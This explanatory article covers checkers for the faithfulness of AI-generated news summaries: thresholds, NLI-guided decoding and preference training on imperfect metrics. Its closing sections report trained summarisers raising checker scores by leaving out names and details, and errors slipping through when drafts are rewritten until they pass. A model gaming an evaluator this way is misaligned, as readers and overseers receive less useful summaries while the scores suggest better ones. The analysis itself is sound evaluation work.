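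Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the feature had also misrepresented headlines from Sky News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 that July, in italics and with a label, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* says that users who switched them on saw a warning that summarisation might change the meaning of headlines.

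These individual cases don't show how often the feature went wrong. But false alarms would do very little harm in notification summaries, because the phone can display the original headlines whenever a checker flags a summary. In the example with 1,000 summaries, this would replace 243 sound summaries unnecessarily, but it would remove 37 of the 50 errors without taking up an editor's time.

### Choosing a threshold

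A checker that gives a score needs a threshold, and moving it trades missed errors for false alarms. These invented results are for the same 1,000 summaries, and assume that an editor takes two minutes to check each flagged one:

| Flag if the score is below | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Correct warnings | Balanced accuracy | Editor's time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
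| 0.20 | 20 | 38 | 34% | 68% | 6 minutes |
| 0.50 | 37 | 243 | 13% | 74% | 15 minutes |
| 0.80 | 46 | 570 | 7% | 66% | 27 minutes |

The middle threshold, 0.50, has the highest balanced accuracy, but it isn't necessarily the best choice. In two hours, an editor could check all 58 summaries flagged at 0.20 and find 20 errors. At 0.50, the editor could check only 60 of the 280 flagged summaries in that time and, taking them in random order, would find about eight errors. For phone notifications, 0.80 might be better because nobody has to review the false alarms.

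A threshold that works for one summarisation system may fail for another. Entailment scores depend on how closely a summary follows the article's wording, as well as on whether it is correct. If a newsroom sets the threshold on summaries that mostly copy the article and then switches to a system that rephrases more, faithful summaries may fall below it. Tang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they replaced separately tuned thresholds with a single one. The newest summaries in their collection came from BART and similar models, so a threshold from that study would be a poor guide for current systems.

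Setting a new threshold takes more labelled data than a newsroom might expect. If 5% of summaries have errors, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 faulty ones. A checker that caught 11 of them would appear to catch 73% of errors, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 89%. A newsroom can get more faulty examples for the same effort by labelling a larger share of the low-scoring summaries. It must then weight the results to reflect how common low scores are, and it still needs to label some high-scoring summaries to find errors the checker misses.

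### A warning from clinical summaries

A study outside news shows how badly a standard threshold can fit. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small NLI model scored every sentence of the 1,800 summaries, with the trial record as the premise.

The mean entailment score was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini. With a mean of 0.16, at most 32% of GPT-4o's sentences in a typical summary can have scored above 0.5, because a larger share would raise the mean even if all the other sentences scored zero. A checker with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore have flagged most of what GPT-4o wrote.

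One annotator rated 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness to test whether the scores were meaningful. Mean entailment had a rank correlation of 0.304 with the combined ratings. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.53, so the relationship could be moderate or almost absent. Mean entailment was also the best of three NLI measures, so the result is a little less convincing than if it had been chosen in advance.

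The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, at an effectively zero −0.058. The summaries also did worst on this aspect, averaging 1.55 out of 3. Williams argues that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score if nothing in the record contradicts it. But an NLI model is supposed to label such a claim neutral and give it a low entailment score. It seems at least as likely that the small model performed poorly on long, structured trial records. The human ratings may also have been so low overall that they varied too little to correlate strongly with any score.

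News articles are easier to read than trial records, and many checkers tested on news are stronger than this one. Even so, an invented name is an unsupported claim, so a newsroom should test its checker on that kind of error instead of relying on an overall correlation.

### Choosing words during generation

Choosing between drafts avoids some of these difficulties. The drafts all describe the same article, so the system can pick the one with the highest score without needing a threshold. But when Falke and colleagues used an NLI model to choose among finished summaries, the number of incorrect summaries rose slightly.

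Sridhar and Visser apply the check earlier, while the summary is still being written. They were encouraged by their finding that summaries with hallucinated entities had lower average entailment scores (0.243 compared with 0.433). Their starting point is beam search, a standard way of generating text that keeps several promising partial summaries and extends each by one word or piece of a word at a time. They add an NLI step:

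1. For each partial summary, list the most probable next words.
2. Complete each option quickly by always taking the most probable word, because NLI models expect whole sentences. During this step, the model pays more attention to the parts of the article most closely related to the partial summary.
3. Score each completed version with an NLI model, using the article as the premise.
4. Combine that score with the summarisation model's own probability for the next word, add the result to the running total, and keep the best partial summaries.

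A weight, α, controls the balance in step 4, but the paper gives it opposite roles in two places:

equation: combined score = (1 − α) × model probability + α × entailment score

algorithm: combined score = α × model probability + (1 − α) × entailment score

The difference can decide which name appears. Suppose a summary of the library story begins "The closure was proposed by Councillor", and the model gives "Brandt" a probability of 0.6 and "Adeyemi" 0.3. The completed versions have entailment scores of 0.2 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, but α = 0.8 is the paper's usual setting:

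| | Brandt | Adeyemi | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 0.28 | 0.78 | Adeyemi |
| Algorithm | 0.52 | 0.42 | Brandt |

The equation is probably the intended version. The text recommends raising α when faithfulness matters more, which makes sense only if α is the weight on entailment. In an example about a car crash involving Venus Williams, all the candidates produced with α at 0 wrongly reported that she had died, while none did with α at 0.2 or 0.8. Anyone who implemented the algorithm as printed with α = 0.8 would give the NLI model only a fifth of the weight.

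Four people rated summaries of 50 articles, half from XSum and half from CNN/DailyMail, for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. The NLI-guided summaries averaged 3.48 and those from ordinary beam search 3.37. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage over two other methods designed to reduce hallucination, which scored 3.21 and 3.32, but not over ordinary beam search. A difference of 0.11 on 50 articles is too small to settle whether the NLI step helps.

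On CNN/DailyMail, every automatic measure favoured ordinary beam search:

| | Beam search | NLI-guided |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.524 | 0.439 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.137 | 0.032 |
| FactCC | 0.352 | 0.219 |
| Question answering | 0.948 | 0.932 |

Beam search also scores higher on CNN/DailyMail in another table in the paper, though the SummaC-Conv scores there are different: 0.683 for beam search and 0.605 for a version of the NLI method. On XSum the automatic results were mixed. Sridhar and Visser suspect that the measures favour summaries that copy more from the article, which is plausible. The human ratings aren't enough to confirm this, because the published averages combine both datasets and the raters may also have preferred beam search on CNN/DailyMail.

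The NLI model can only choose among the continuations that the summarisation model generates, and all of them may contain an error. In one of their examples, an article reported that Atletico Madrid had lost to a late goal by a Brazilian player called Charles. Ordinary beam search credited the only goal to Cristiano Ronaldo. An NLI-guided version removed Ronaldo and got the result right, but wrote that Atletico "lost 1-0 to Charles at the Nou Camp", which treated the player as a team and added a stadium that the article doesn't mention.

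The method is also slow, because the system has to complete and score many possible summaries to choose each word. Checking less often may be enough, since running the NLI step every two, four or eight tokens gave identical automatic scores on XSum.

### Training on imperfect checkers

A developer can use the scores once, to train a better summarisation model, instead of checking every word during generation. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) did this in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, using two checkers, SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore. SBERTScore measures how similar in meaning the summary's sentences are to those in the source.

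1. The model writes two similar summaries of the same text. These might be its two most probable outputs from beam search, or the best of those and one that always takes the most probable next word.
2. Each checker chooses the summary it scores higher.
3. If the checkers disagree, the researchers discard the pair. This removed between 27% and 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs, learning to make the preferred summary more likely than the other.

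Keeping the two summaries similar means that a preference is more likely to reflect a factual difference, such as a changed name, than a difference in style. Training uses direct preference optimisation, for which the paper prints this expression:

log σ(β(f(preferred) − f(rejected)))

Here f is the log probability the model assigns to a summary, β sets how much the difference counts, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The expression increases as the preferred summary becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The paper calls it a loss, which training would normally minimise, so a minus sign is presumably missing.

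The researchers measured the results with AlignScore, a checker that they had not used to choose the pairs. These are the scores on XSum when the second summary in each pair always took the most probable next word:

| | Before training | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both, with disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 68.2 | 73.9 | 75.8 |
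| Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 82.5 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |

Training on one checker helped the two older models but slightly lowered the scores of the newer ones. With both checkers and the filter, all four improved, though Llama and DeepSeek gained only about a point. The choice of pairs also mattered, as GPT-J's score fell from 59.7 to 54.1 when it learned from its two best beam search outputs with SummaC alone.

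Compared with using both checkers on every pair, discarding the pairs on which they disagreed raised the score in seven of eight settings on XSum but only four of eight on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts.

Training raised the scores but lowered the overall quality of some models' summaries. Ye and colleagues asked a version of ChatGPT to compare the overall quality of summaries from before and after training. On XSum, it chose the new summary in 51% of comparisons for BART, but in only 39% to 44% for the other three models. Its explanations indicated that the trained models left out details. A summary with fewer details has less to get wrong, so leaving out a person's name can raise its faithfulness score without making it more useful. The filtered training data from Nan and colleagues had a similar effect in one case.

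### Why a checker becomes a weaker test

Once a system uses a checker to choose its summaries, a high score from that checker is no longer good evidence that they are faithful. In the earlier example of 1,000 summaries, discarding the 280 that the checker flagged removes 74% of the errors and lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.8%. But if the newsroom then uses the same checker to measure the quality of the remaining 720, all of them pass, including the 13 with errors.

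Rewriting until a summary passes is riskier, because each new draft is another chance for an error to go undetected. Suppose an article is so confusing that all ten drafts contain an error, and each faulty draft has a 25.6% chance of passing. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.744¹⁰, or about 95%.

Training can do the same thing more systematically, because the model learns whatever raises the score. It may become more accurate, but it may also copy more from the article, drop names or make errors that the checker tends to miss. SummaC often misses misleading pronouns, so training a model on its scores alone would do little to reduce them.

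Ye and colleagues reduced this problem by training on two checkers and evaluating with others. Some of it may remain, because AlignScore and SummaC are both entailment checkers and may overlook the same errors. The evaluation relied on automatic measures and ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much of BART's 24-point gain a human reader would notice.

A newsroom that uses one checker to choose or train summaries should measure the results with a different kind of checker and have people read a random sample. The sample has to include summaries that passed, since those contain the errors that the first checker missed. Counting the names in the summaries before and after the change also helps show whether the system has become more accurate or just includes less information.
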